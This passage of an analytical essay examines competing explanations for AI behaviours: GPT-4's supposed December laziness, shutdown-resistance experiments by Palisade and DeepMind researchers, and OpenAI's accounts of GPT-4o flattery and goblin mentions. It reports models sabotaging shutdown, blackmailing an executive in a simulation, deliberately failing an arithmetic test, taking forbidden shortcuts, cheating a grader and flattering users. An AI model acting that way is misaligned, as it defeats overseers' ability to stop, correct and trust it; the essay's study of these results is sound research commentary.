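One user wondered whether language models get seasonal depression, reasoning that a model that imitates people and knows the date might be less useful in winter. In the same reply, the user suggested a more ordinary explanation, that people find it hard to judge how well a complex system performs. Someone else asked whether users had come to expect more of the model or were giving it a wider range of tasks.

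OpenAI was more cautious than many of its users. The company said in follow-up posts, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, that only some prompts might be affected, and that separate training runs can produce models with noticeably different styles even from the same data. During a similar scare earlier that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found that GPT-4's behaviour had changed on certain prompts, but found no evidence that it had become less capable.

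The winter break hypothesis was odd but not absurd. Language models learn from human writing, and ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the current date. The hypothesis also led to a prediction that anyone with access to the model could test.

### One large test and one small one

Rob Lynch, an AI enthusiast, published a test on 11 December, which Willison (2023) reproduced. Lynch repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task, changing only the date in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message). The 477 responses with a May date averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 with a December date averaged 4,086. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread in the data, gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

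Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the difference, but the difference was only 212 characters, or about 5%. The p-value implies that lengths within each month had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen December response would still be longer than a May one about 41% of the time.

At least one repeat used only 80 responses per month. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* reports that its p-value was about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Many readers would call that a failed replication, but the sample was too small to justify this. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and the standard error depends on the number of responses, n:

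standard error = 630 × √(2/n)

With 477 responses per month, the standard error of the difference is about 41 characters, so a difference of 212 is 5.2 times as large. With 80 responses per month, the standard error is about 100, and the same difference is 2.1 times as large. Even if Lynch's effect was real and exactly as big as it looked, a test with 80 responses per month would miss it about 44% of the time. If December's responses were again the shorter ones, the "failed" test would be mild evidence for Lynch's effect, because a p-value of 0.089 is about four times as probable under that effect as under no effect.

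Lynch's method was also disputed. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that Lynch's t-test was invalid because response lengths don't follow a bell curve. Arawjo used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. "Invalid" seems too strong for Lynch's sample, because averages of 477 responses approximately follow a bell curve even when individual lengths are fairly irregular. But tests for irregular data often compare ranks instead of averages, and the two kinds of test can disagree if a few very short responses pull an average down. A chart of all the lengths would have helped to settle the dispute.

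TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* adds that someone had independently reproduced Lynch's result. A larger repeat would have been more useful than an argument about which small repeat to believe. Lynch's test cost about $28, or 3 cents per response. At that price, a repeat with 190 responses for each month would have cost around $11 and had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect the size of Lynch's.

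### December, or any other date

Even a perfect replication would have shown only that response lengths differ between May and December. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* advises researchers to ask what the data would look like if their theory were false. If any change of date shifted response length in a direction unrelated to the season, December responses would still come out shorter than May responses half the time. Lynch's result would therefore favour the winter-break explanation over this alternative by only about 2 to 1, however many responses Lynch collected.

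People could have tested the main rivals in 2023 as follows:

| Explanation | Prediction | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 slows down in December | Less complete work for December dates than for other months, on many tasks | Run several tasks with dates from all twelve months |
| Any change of date alters the answers | Other months differ from one another too, with no seasonal pattern | The same twelve-month test |
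| The November version is lazier | It leaves more work undone than the June version, whatever the date | Give both versions the same tasks and date |
| Users expect more or set harder tasks | Old prompts get answers as good as before | Rerun saved prompts from before the complaints |

At Lynch's prices, the twelve-month test would have cost about $70 with 190 responses for each month.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine other models, giving them standard test questions with every date in 2024. Changing only the date moved accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems. The researchers looked for patterns in the multiple-choice results and found no consistent trend over the year. If models pick up a December slump from human writing, models trained on similar text should share it, but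 a given date moved two models in the same direction only 51% of the time, about as often as chance.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that the wording of answers was also sensitive to the date. They tested six models, and switching between two plausible dates changed the length of an answer by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. January dates had unusually large effects on one Llama model, while the year mattered more than the month for two other models. These figures describe changes in individual answers, so they are not directly comparable with Lynch's averages, but they make it much more plausible that May and December could differ for no seasonal reason. Neither study tested GPT-4 Turbo, so the winter break could still have been real for that model.

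The new version was another plausible cause, especially since the complaints started in November. Aider, a tool that uses language models to edit code, measured laziness more directly than Lynch did, by counting comments such as "add logic here" in place of finished code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that the November version passed 20% of 89 tasks and the June version 26%, even though more than a quarter of the tasks were too long for the June version. Asking for the edits in a different format raised the November version's score to 61% and the June version's to 59%, and cut the number of tasks with lazy comments from 12 to 4 for the November version. The requested format therefore made far more difference than the version. Telling the model that the user had no hands and would tip $2,000, a popular remedy for laziness, made the scores worse.

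Companies can also change a model without telling users, though a simple daily check may reveal the change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Sonnet 5 the same questions every day, and also asking for its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on those six days and 71.0 on the days when it answered January. A switch between versions would explain both changes, though only Anthropic could confirm it. In 2023, users had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the model had not changed since 11 November. Daily answers to a few fixed prompts would have given them some independent evidence.

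On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", without naming a cause. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said soon afterwards that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy", as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*. December had also ended by then, so an improvement would have fitted both the winter-break explanation and a fault in the old model. Testing the old model with a January date and the new one with a December date would have distinguished between these explanations. It is also unclear whether there was an improvement, since a forum post, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, reports that the new model did worse on Aider's benchmark.

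### Motives and single causes

In both stories, the machines had motives that people recognise in themselves. The bots wanted privacy or to save time, and GPT-4 wanted a holiday. Both stories also reduced messy events to a single cause, which people often find satisfying. The rival accounts were less appealing. The researchers' explanation of the garbled English involved no motive, and the complaints about GPT-4 may have had several causes, including a new version, unsuitable prompts and higher expectations.

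Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* treated Lynch's impressive p-value as proof of the whole winter break explanation, when it was evidence only that response lengths differed between two dates. The article also reported the lengths in tokens, the word fragments that models process, instead of characters, which made the responses sound several times longer than they were. TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break'* was more tentative, but still used the difference in length to suggest that the model had learned the habit from people.

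These features may not be why the stories spread. Batra called some of the coverage "clickbaity", and a frightening or funny headline can attract readers who don't believe it. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving people both explanations of the same behaviour, with the same length and headline, and asking which they believe and which they would share.

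## Whether shutdown resistance shows a survival drive or unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. As with the negotiating bots and the "lazy" GPT-4, many readers inferred a human motive, in this case a wish to survive. Researchers at Google DeepMind then reran the experiment with clearer instructions, and the interference disappeared. Other readers concluded that the models had simply misunderstood their instructions. This second explanation has better evidence than the first, but some people are more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

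### Palisade's experiments

*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade's first full account, describes a model that worked through simple maths problems on a computer, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it received a warning that the computer was about to shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown program and carry on.

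OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models still interfered in some runs, all of them OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models complied whether or not they were given it.

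Some commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down can't finish its task. Palisade tried four clearer versions, which reduced interference with shutdown but did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 47% of runs when told to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

Palisade also looked for signs of a survival motive. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Warning a model that this was its only copy and that it would "never run again" increased resistance in every model tested. Palisade noted that this warning was especially unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

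When Palisade asked why they had resisted shutdown, the models often said they had needed to finish the task. Some said they had ignored the instruction to allow shutdown because it came from the user, and the developer's instructions ranked higher. Palisade tested this explanation by moving the instruction into the system prompt, where developers put theirs. Resistance increased, so the explanation was probably a rationalisation.

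### What readers concluded

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported an AI safety company's claim that chatbots might be developing a "survival drive". The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'* said some models were learning to fight for their survival.

Palisade had claimed less than this. Its July post treats a survival drive as one hypothesis, and a team member commented below it that they had come away thinking it a poor explanation. Live Science also quotes Palisade's most likely explanation, that training teaches some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. On that account, a model stays on only to finish the task.

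### The DeepMind reanalysis

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, built their own version of the experiment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, which had counted only successful sabotage. In their version a model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A model that first tried to save its answers had failed. They ran each condition 1,000 times:

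| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

When Gemini had the simple instruction and still didn't comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. In the discussion of the reanalysis, one of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, a player may well assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

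The clearest wording also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting in 500 runs. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes an independent check using Palisade's code and measure. With an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini interfered in about 15 of 100 runs, and with DeepMind-style wording it interfered in none. A low rate of interference could still go undetected in a test of this size. If the true rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no interference in 100 runs. With 1,000 runs, there would be the same chance of missing a rate of 0.3%.

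The last two rows of the table are the best evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that valued its continued existence would have as much reason to resist after finishing its task as before, and more reason if it was about to be replaced. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded from this that the experiment had too many confounding factors to provide good evidence of a survival drive, but they allowed that the models might have a mild preference for staying on.

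### What the clearer wording did not explain

Gemini's reasoning suggested the new explanation, but in Palisade's first tests Gemini never sabotaged the shutdown when told to allow it. The most striking interference came from o3. OpenAI doesn't show o3's reasoning to users, so the DeepMind researchers could test the wording on o3 but could not check whether it had been confused in the same way.

The DeepMind researchers' successful prompt also changed two things at once. It gave shutdown priority, and it told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini sometimes seemed to treat doing nothing as compliance. It is therefore unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement. Palisade's clearer prompts only set the priority, and they worked less well even when the DeepMind researchers tried them in their own version of the experiment.

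Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction about it. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority "over literally any other instruction".

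Live Science reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions, which is very different from Thorstad's figures. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. Thorstad's percentages are for instructions in the user's message, and Palisade had already found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt. BlueDot reports that Palisade's resistance rate for o4-mini with the instruction in the system prompt was 23.4%.

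Moving the shutdown instruction from the user message to the system prompt made resistance more common. Thorstad's conclusion that the problem lay largely with one model therefore fits the results for user messages better than those for system prompts. Unclear wording doesn't explain the increase, because the sentence is equally clear in either place and a developer's instruction is supposed to carry more weight. Palisade said it didn't know why resistance increased.

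Clarifying the instructions does little to show why a model resisted shutdown. Saying that shutdown outranks the task helps a model that was confused about what the user wanted, but it also puts more pressure on a model that understood and gave too much weight to finishing the task. Resistance should fall in both cases, so even a large drop has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two explanations.

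A commenter on the reanalysis made a similar objection, suggesting that the model may have recognised that staying on would help it reach its goal, but cared more about explicit instructions once it had them. One of the researchers replied that wanting to stay on to finish a task is different from a general drive to survive, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of the general drive. I think the researcher is right about the general drive, but the researcher also concedes that confusion may not fully explain the model's behaviour.

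By March 2026 the caveats had largely gone. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), written under the guidance of the same two researchers, describes the behaviour as "an artifact of unclear instructions, not self-preservation". It also proposes a general rule that if clarifying the priorities eliminates a behaviour, ambiguity was probably the cause. But a model might understand its instructions and disregard them until someone insists, in which case the rule would wrongly attribute its behaviour to ambiguity.

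The same essay also describes a test of a different behaviour. DeepSeek's R1 model often did badly on purpose in an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic instead of releasing it. The researchers removed a sentence that made a low score look like the user's wish, and marked the passage about consequences as meant only for developers. Deliberate failure fell from about 60% of runs to 6.5%. This is stronger evidence of confusion because the researchers didn't order R1 to try harder. But a note telling models to ignore the consequences could also weaken a real wish to avoid them.

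### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations of shutdown resistance are worth separating, and they make different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | Survival drive | Unclear instructions | Priority on finishing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown clearly outranks the task | Some resistance remains, if the drive is strong | Resistance disappears | Resistance falls, perhaps to zero |
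| Shutdown comes after the task | Resistance continues | Resistance disappears | Resistance disappears |
| Shutdown is permanent | Resistance rises | Little change | Little change |
| The task is more important | Little change | Little change | Resistance rises |

The first two changes count against a strong survival drive, but do little to distinguish between the other two explanations. Palisade's "never run again" warning increased resistance, while the DeepMind warning about replacement had no effect. However, the DeepMind researchers added their warning only after telling the model that shutdown took priority, when compliance was already 100%. Their result shows that any wish to survive was too weak to overcome a clear instruction, but not whether such a wish could affect behaviour when instructions are ambiguous.

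A more sensitive test would start with wording that produces resistance in about half of runs. Researchers could then compare a permanent shutdown with one followed by a restart the next morning. Both descriptions should be equally dramatic, because a dire warning may itself suggest to a model that it is in a story about an AI fighting for its life.

Evidence from other scenarios makes it harder to dismiss self-preservation altogether. *The Law of Stop* summarises an Anthropic study in which leading models, threatened with decommissioning in a simulated company, blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs. A commenter on the DeepMind reanalysis pointed out that most models still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have the same aims, which an unfinished task can't easily explain. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and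 the models' doubts about the setup.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test whether the models' written reasons affected their choices in this blackmail scenario. They removed sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" from the reasoning of four models, and kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. This had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, whereas removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Such remarks are therefore poor evidence of a survival drive, though this test would not detect a drive that never appeared in the text.

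Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the University of California also found models acting to protect other models from shutdown. This behaviour would not be expected if each model had a drive to preserve only itself. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

### Tests from 2026

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the circumstances more systematically. It gave ten models seven workplace tasks, some involving shutdown and others involving budgets or computing quotas. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these.

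With clear rules and an open official route, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Blocking the official route raised the rate to 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Making the rules vague added only 4.8 points. Both unclear rules and the need to finish seem to matter, though the need to finish mattered more in these tasks.

Describing the task as critical made no difference, and adding language about existential stakes lowered the rate by 0.5 points. The first result seems to count against a priority on finishing tasks and the second against a survival drive, but neither is a strong test. The official route was open in both conditions, so a model could nearly always succeed without breaking a rule, however strong its motivation. Raising the stakes with the official route blocked would be more informative.

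In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed another ambiguity, whether a request to stop is genuine. An agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, so ignoring such text can be sensible. They inserted stop requests into records of programming work and let seven recent models check a digital signature to see whether the request came from an authorised operator.

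Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. In earlier runs on that set without the signature system, Qwen's rate was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%. Doubt about who was asking could explain much of that difference, although DeepSeek V4 Pro complied slightly more often without the system.

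Doubt about whether the request was authentic can't explain the cases in which a model confirmed the signature and still didn't stop. These cases made up 61% of the failures in recorded conversations with real developers, but only 11% on Terminal-Bench 2. In one case, Kimi K3 verified the request and then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted". It looks like the model prioritised finishing the task, as Palisade had proposed.

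But some of the apparent resistance was probably a simple mistake. In 18.5% of the failures in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop, gave no reason for delay, and then chose the option to postpone rather than terminate. Biyani and colleagues could check this by repeating the test with plainer names for the options. If those failures disappeared but the ones where the model cited unfinished work remained, unclear instructions and a priority on finishing tasks would each explain part of the resistance.

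## OpenAI's explanations of GPT-4o's flattery and of the goblins

Palisade and its critics could change what they told OpenAI's models, but they couldn't see how OpenAI had trained them. A company investigating its own model can also inspect the training data and the rewards. OpenAI has twice traced an unwanted habit to a reward used in training. The first was GPT-4o's flattery of its users in April 2025, and the second, a year later, was newer models' repeated mentions of goblins.

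### Two accounts of the flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The commentary *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* called the explanation "paper thin".

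OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its "early assessment" was that together they may have produced the flattery. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had jointly weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

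The second account therefore gave several causes instead of one. In it, OpenAI also explained why it had launched the update. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but it did well on the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. Willison (2025), who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

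Other research makes OpenAI's account plausible. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of such habits, describes a study by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people, participants preferred assistants that validated them, even though the validation made them less willing to repair conflicts with others. If a trial measures whether users like a model, its results can't show whether the model is better or just more flattering.

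The same review also suggests a rival explanation, that adjustments to GPT-4o's default personality may have increased the flattery even without the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI's first post mentioned these adjustments, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that training five models to sound warmer made them affirm false beliefs more often. Restoring the old model removed every change at once, so it couldn't show which ones mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the update several times, leaving out a different change each time, and it reported no such test. But the company called its account an early assessment, and it could safely restore the old model without knowing the cause.

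### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In April 2026, people looking through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, found an instruction telling the new GPT-5.5 model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, pigeons and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI published its explanation after people began discussing the discovery.

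According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed. A word that was rare to begin with can still be rare after a 175% rise.

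Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI found they were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a system prompt with instructions to be a playful, nerdy mentor and enjoy the world's strangeness. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

To see how large this difference is, imagine a million responses containing 3,000 mentions (the totals are invented, but the shares are OpenAI's):

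Nerdy: 2,000 mentions in 25,000 responses = 80 per 1,000

All others: 1,000 mentions in 975,000 responses ≈ 1.03 per 1,000

80 / 1.03 ≈ 78

Responses using the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses. But a third of the mentions occurred in responses that didn't use that personality, so a complete explanation also has to cover those.

OpenAI then examined the rewards, using Codex to compare outputs generated during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

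The company proposed that the habit had spread in two ways. The model uses the same adjustable numbers in every setting, so a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt can appear without it. OpenAI also reuses some of a model's outputs as examples for later training. If those outputs mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its outputs may also become training examples.

### Was it an internet trend?

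The goblins might instead have come from the models' training text. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, points out that people on Tumblr and Reddit often call themselves goblins, and that OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on text from both sites. OpenAI rejected a general internet trend as the explanation because the company would expect a trend to spread more evenly across ChatGPT, instead of clustering in one personality.

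This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that had learned playful goblin talk from Tumblr would probably also use it most when told to be playful. The clustering under the Nerdy prompt therefore fits that explanation too. The blogger andreea makes a related point in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, which is that the model could have picked up the word from the internet and the reward could then have made it common.

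The dates support this combination. Ace Linguist reported that goblins and gremlins appeared regularly in its author's own chats from late March 2025. ChatGPT's "nerd" personality arrived with GPT-5 that August (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could have been training for the personality before releasing it, and one person's chats are a small sample. But the company also acknowledged that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and linked to a Reddit thread about what ChatGPT calls people. Despite its title, OpenAI's post mostly gives evidence about why goblins multiplied, and much less about where the first ones came from.

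OpenAI could test how much internet text contributed by counting creature words in a model trained only on existing text, without rewards. andreea suggests comparing with the "Instant" models, which answer without long reasoning. If internet text were the main cause, those models should mention goblins too. OpenAI's published trend covers the "Thinking" models, so it doesn't show whether internet text was the main cause.

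### What the reward audit adds

Saying that a habit grew because training rewarded it is circular unless someone can identify the reward and show that it favours the habit.

The audit could have undermined OpenAI's explanation by showing that mentions of goblins had no effect on the Nerdy reward. The evidence is also better than what researchers have for some other verbal habits. Wu, Li and colleagues describe a study by Juzek and Ward of 21 words that language models overuse in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward suspected that training on human preferences was the cause but could not establish the mechanism.

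The result could be due to chance, because OpenAI picked out one reward after looking at several. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. A reward with no preference for creatures would do this well about 1.3% of the time. If OpenAI had checked 20 such rewards, the chance of at least one doing this well would be almost a quarter, which is the same problem as in the dead salmon study. With 42 datasets, that chance would fall below 1%. In either case, the lucky result could have come from any of the rewards, so it would be quite a coincidence if it came from the one for the personality where OpenAI had already found most of the goblins.

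It is harder to tell whether the reward favoured goblins themselves or something that came with them. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. An easy test would be to replace "little goblin" with "little glitch" in the same outputs and score them again. If the scores stayed the same, creature words would be just one sign of a style that the reward scored highly. The reward would still have encouraged goblins, but filtering out creature words would leave the rest of the style in place.

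*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied reward models, programs trained to score outputs as people would. It traced some of their biases to their training data, then retrained the models on pairs of examples chosen to penalise the unwanted preferences. The average gap between the models' preferences and people's fell by 6.9%. OpenAI's post reports no comparable retraining of the Nerdy reward.

### Whether the habit spread

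To explain why goblins also appeared outside the Nerdy personality, OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" the broader habit came from training the Nerdy personality.

Parallel rises are what one would expect if the habit had spread. But they would also appear if something else had encouraged goblins in every setting, such as example answers that already contained them. The rises also reveal something about the factor of 78. Suppose mentions under the Nerdy prompt went from 20 per 1,000 responses to 80, a fourfold rise. The same proportional rise elsewhere might be from 0.25 per 1,000 to 1. Nerdy responses would be 80 times as rich in goblins after training, but they would have been 80 times as rich before it as well. The training that OpenAI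 tracked therefore can't have created most of the gap between Nerdy and other responses. The Nerdy prompt itself may have done so, or earlier training. (User traffic may differ from training samples, so this is only a rough inference.)

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count how often each mentions goblins without the Nerdy prompt. This would be expensive for a leading model, but researchers can try something similar on small ones. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on example answers that mentioned goblins. They gave the models a fixed system prompt during training, then tested them under many others. One of the training prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

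When a model learned the habit under that line, it mostly stayed there. The goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others. The result changed when the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. Averaged over three training prompts, the share of answers that mentioned goblins was as follows:

| Goblin training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
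|---|---|---|
| With the training prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the training prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, the second round of training raised the rate under other prompts by more than 20 points, even though none of its examples used those prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose that models have a default character that influences them in every setting. Across 120 trained models, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt produced internal activations closer to the default ones.

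These results count against the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation, that training one personality is enough to make a habit general. They fit better with the idea that the models already mentioned goblins occasionally and the Nerdy reward then strengthened a general habit. That would also explain the mentions of goblins in March 2025.

However, Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit through examples, whereas OpenAI's explanation starts with a reward. In a separate experiment, Zhao's team used rewards to train a small model on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. So habits learned from rewards can spread widely, at least when the training prompt is an ordinary programming prompt.

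Zhao and colleagues also found a way to limit the spread. They trained models on goblin examples under a generic "helpful assistant" prompt and penalised changes in how the models answered without a system prompt. In one model, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed around 60%. Adding the same penalty to Nerdy training would test OpenAI's explanation. Goblins should become rarer outside the Nerdy personality if they spread from it, but not if they came from example answers used in every setting.

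### The fall and the return

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If former Nerdy responses had become like all the others, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The observed fall is evidence against the rival explanation that people who chose the personality liked to talk about fantasy games, because those people would have kept talking about them under another setting.

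The fall in goblins is weak evidence that the reward was responsible, because removing a prompt that brings them out should reduce them whether the model learned the habit from a reward or from Tumblr text.

Then GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. This rules out the personality setting as the only cause. OpenAI said the increase happened because GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. A search of the model's training examples found many answers that contained "goblin" and "gremlin".

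OpenAI explained the failed prediction after the event, which is often a bad sign, but it had some separate evidence. The example answers contained goblins, and the proposed feedback loop would have been hard to believe if they hadn't. This shows that GPT-5.5 had goblins to learn from, but not that those goblins came from Nerdy training. andreea asks what share of the examples were written by models, which OpenAI's post doesn't give. If people wrote most of the goblin examples, the loop would explain much less.

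The explanation has several links, and the evidence for them varies:

| Proposed link | Evidence from OpenAI | How it was established |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy setting brings out goblins | Mentions were concentrated there and fell when OpenAI retired it | Correlation, then intervention |
| The Nerdy reward favours outputs with goblins | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | Direct comparison of scores, without editing the outputs |
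| The reward made goblins more common | Mentions rose during training | Inferred |
| The habit spread from Nerdy training | Mentions rose in parallel without the prompt | Inferred from correlation |
| Example answers passed it to GPT-5.5 | Many examples contained creature words | Inferred from their presence |

OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This was a sensible way to get rid of goblins, but making both changes together makes it hard to tell which one mattered. If the next model stopped mentioning goblins, filtering alone could explain it, wherever the examples had come from. Training small models with each change separately would be more informative.

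### How certain the explanation became

OpenAI wrote that the evidence "suggests" the habit had spread, but also that it had found the "root cause". Some readers kept only the more confident version. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that the Nerdy personality "drove" 66.7% of goblin mentions, but OpenAI had shown only that those mentions occurred under that personality. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, treated the case as confirmation that a reward for one setting can change a leading model's behaviour in others.

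The same essay makes a better point, that OpenAI could catch the habit because anyone can search for a single noun. A change in how a model frames an argument would be much harder to count. andreea adds that users first complained about overfamiliarity, and asks what became of that complaint. In its post, OpenAI explains the goblins but doesn't say whether the model also became more complimentary or whether the Nerdy reward encouraged that too. OpenAI may have investigated the part of the problem that was easiest to measure.

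andreea also criticises the lack of absolute rates, confidence intervals and measurements after the fix. These are reasonable requests. Northeastern Global News (2026) described retiring the personality as a quick fix, and quoted an academic, Riedl, who expected something similar to happen again. That description leaves out the changes OpenAI made to its rewards and data. It fits the instruction in Codex better, which only told GPT-5.5 to avoid a habit it had already learned.

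The reward probably did make goblins more common, and OpenAI tested that part of its explanation better than most companies or readers test theirs. But calling the reward the root cause was premature. OpenAI could have rescored edited outputs and tried the Nerdy prompt on models trained before the reward existed. Both tests would have taken little effort, and because the verbal habit was harmless, there was plenty of time to run them. A faulty reward is also a convenient place to stop investigating because the company can remove it. Accident researchers know the same temptation from other industries.

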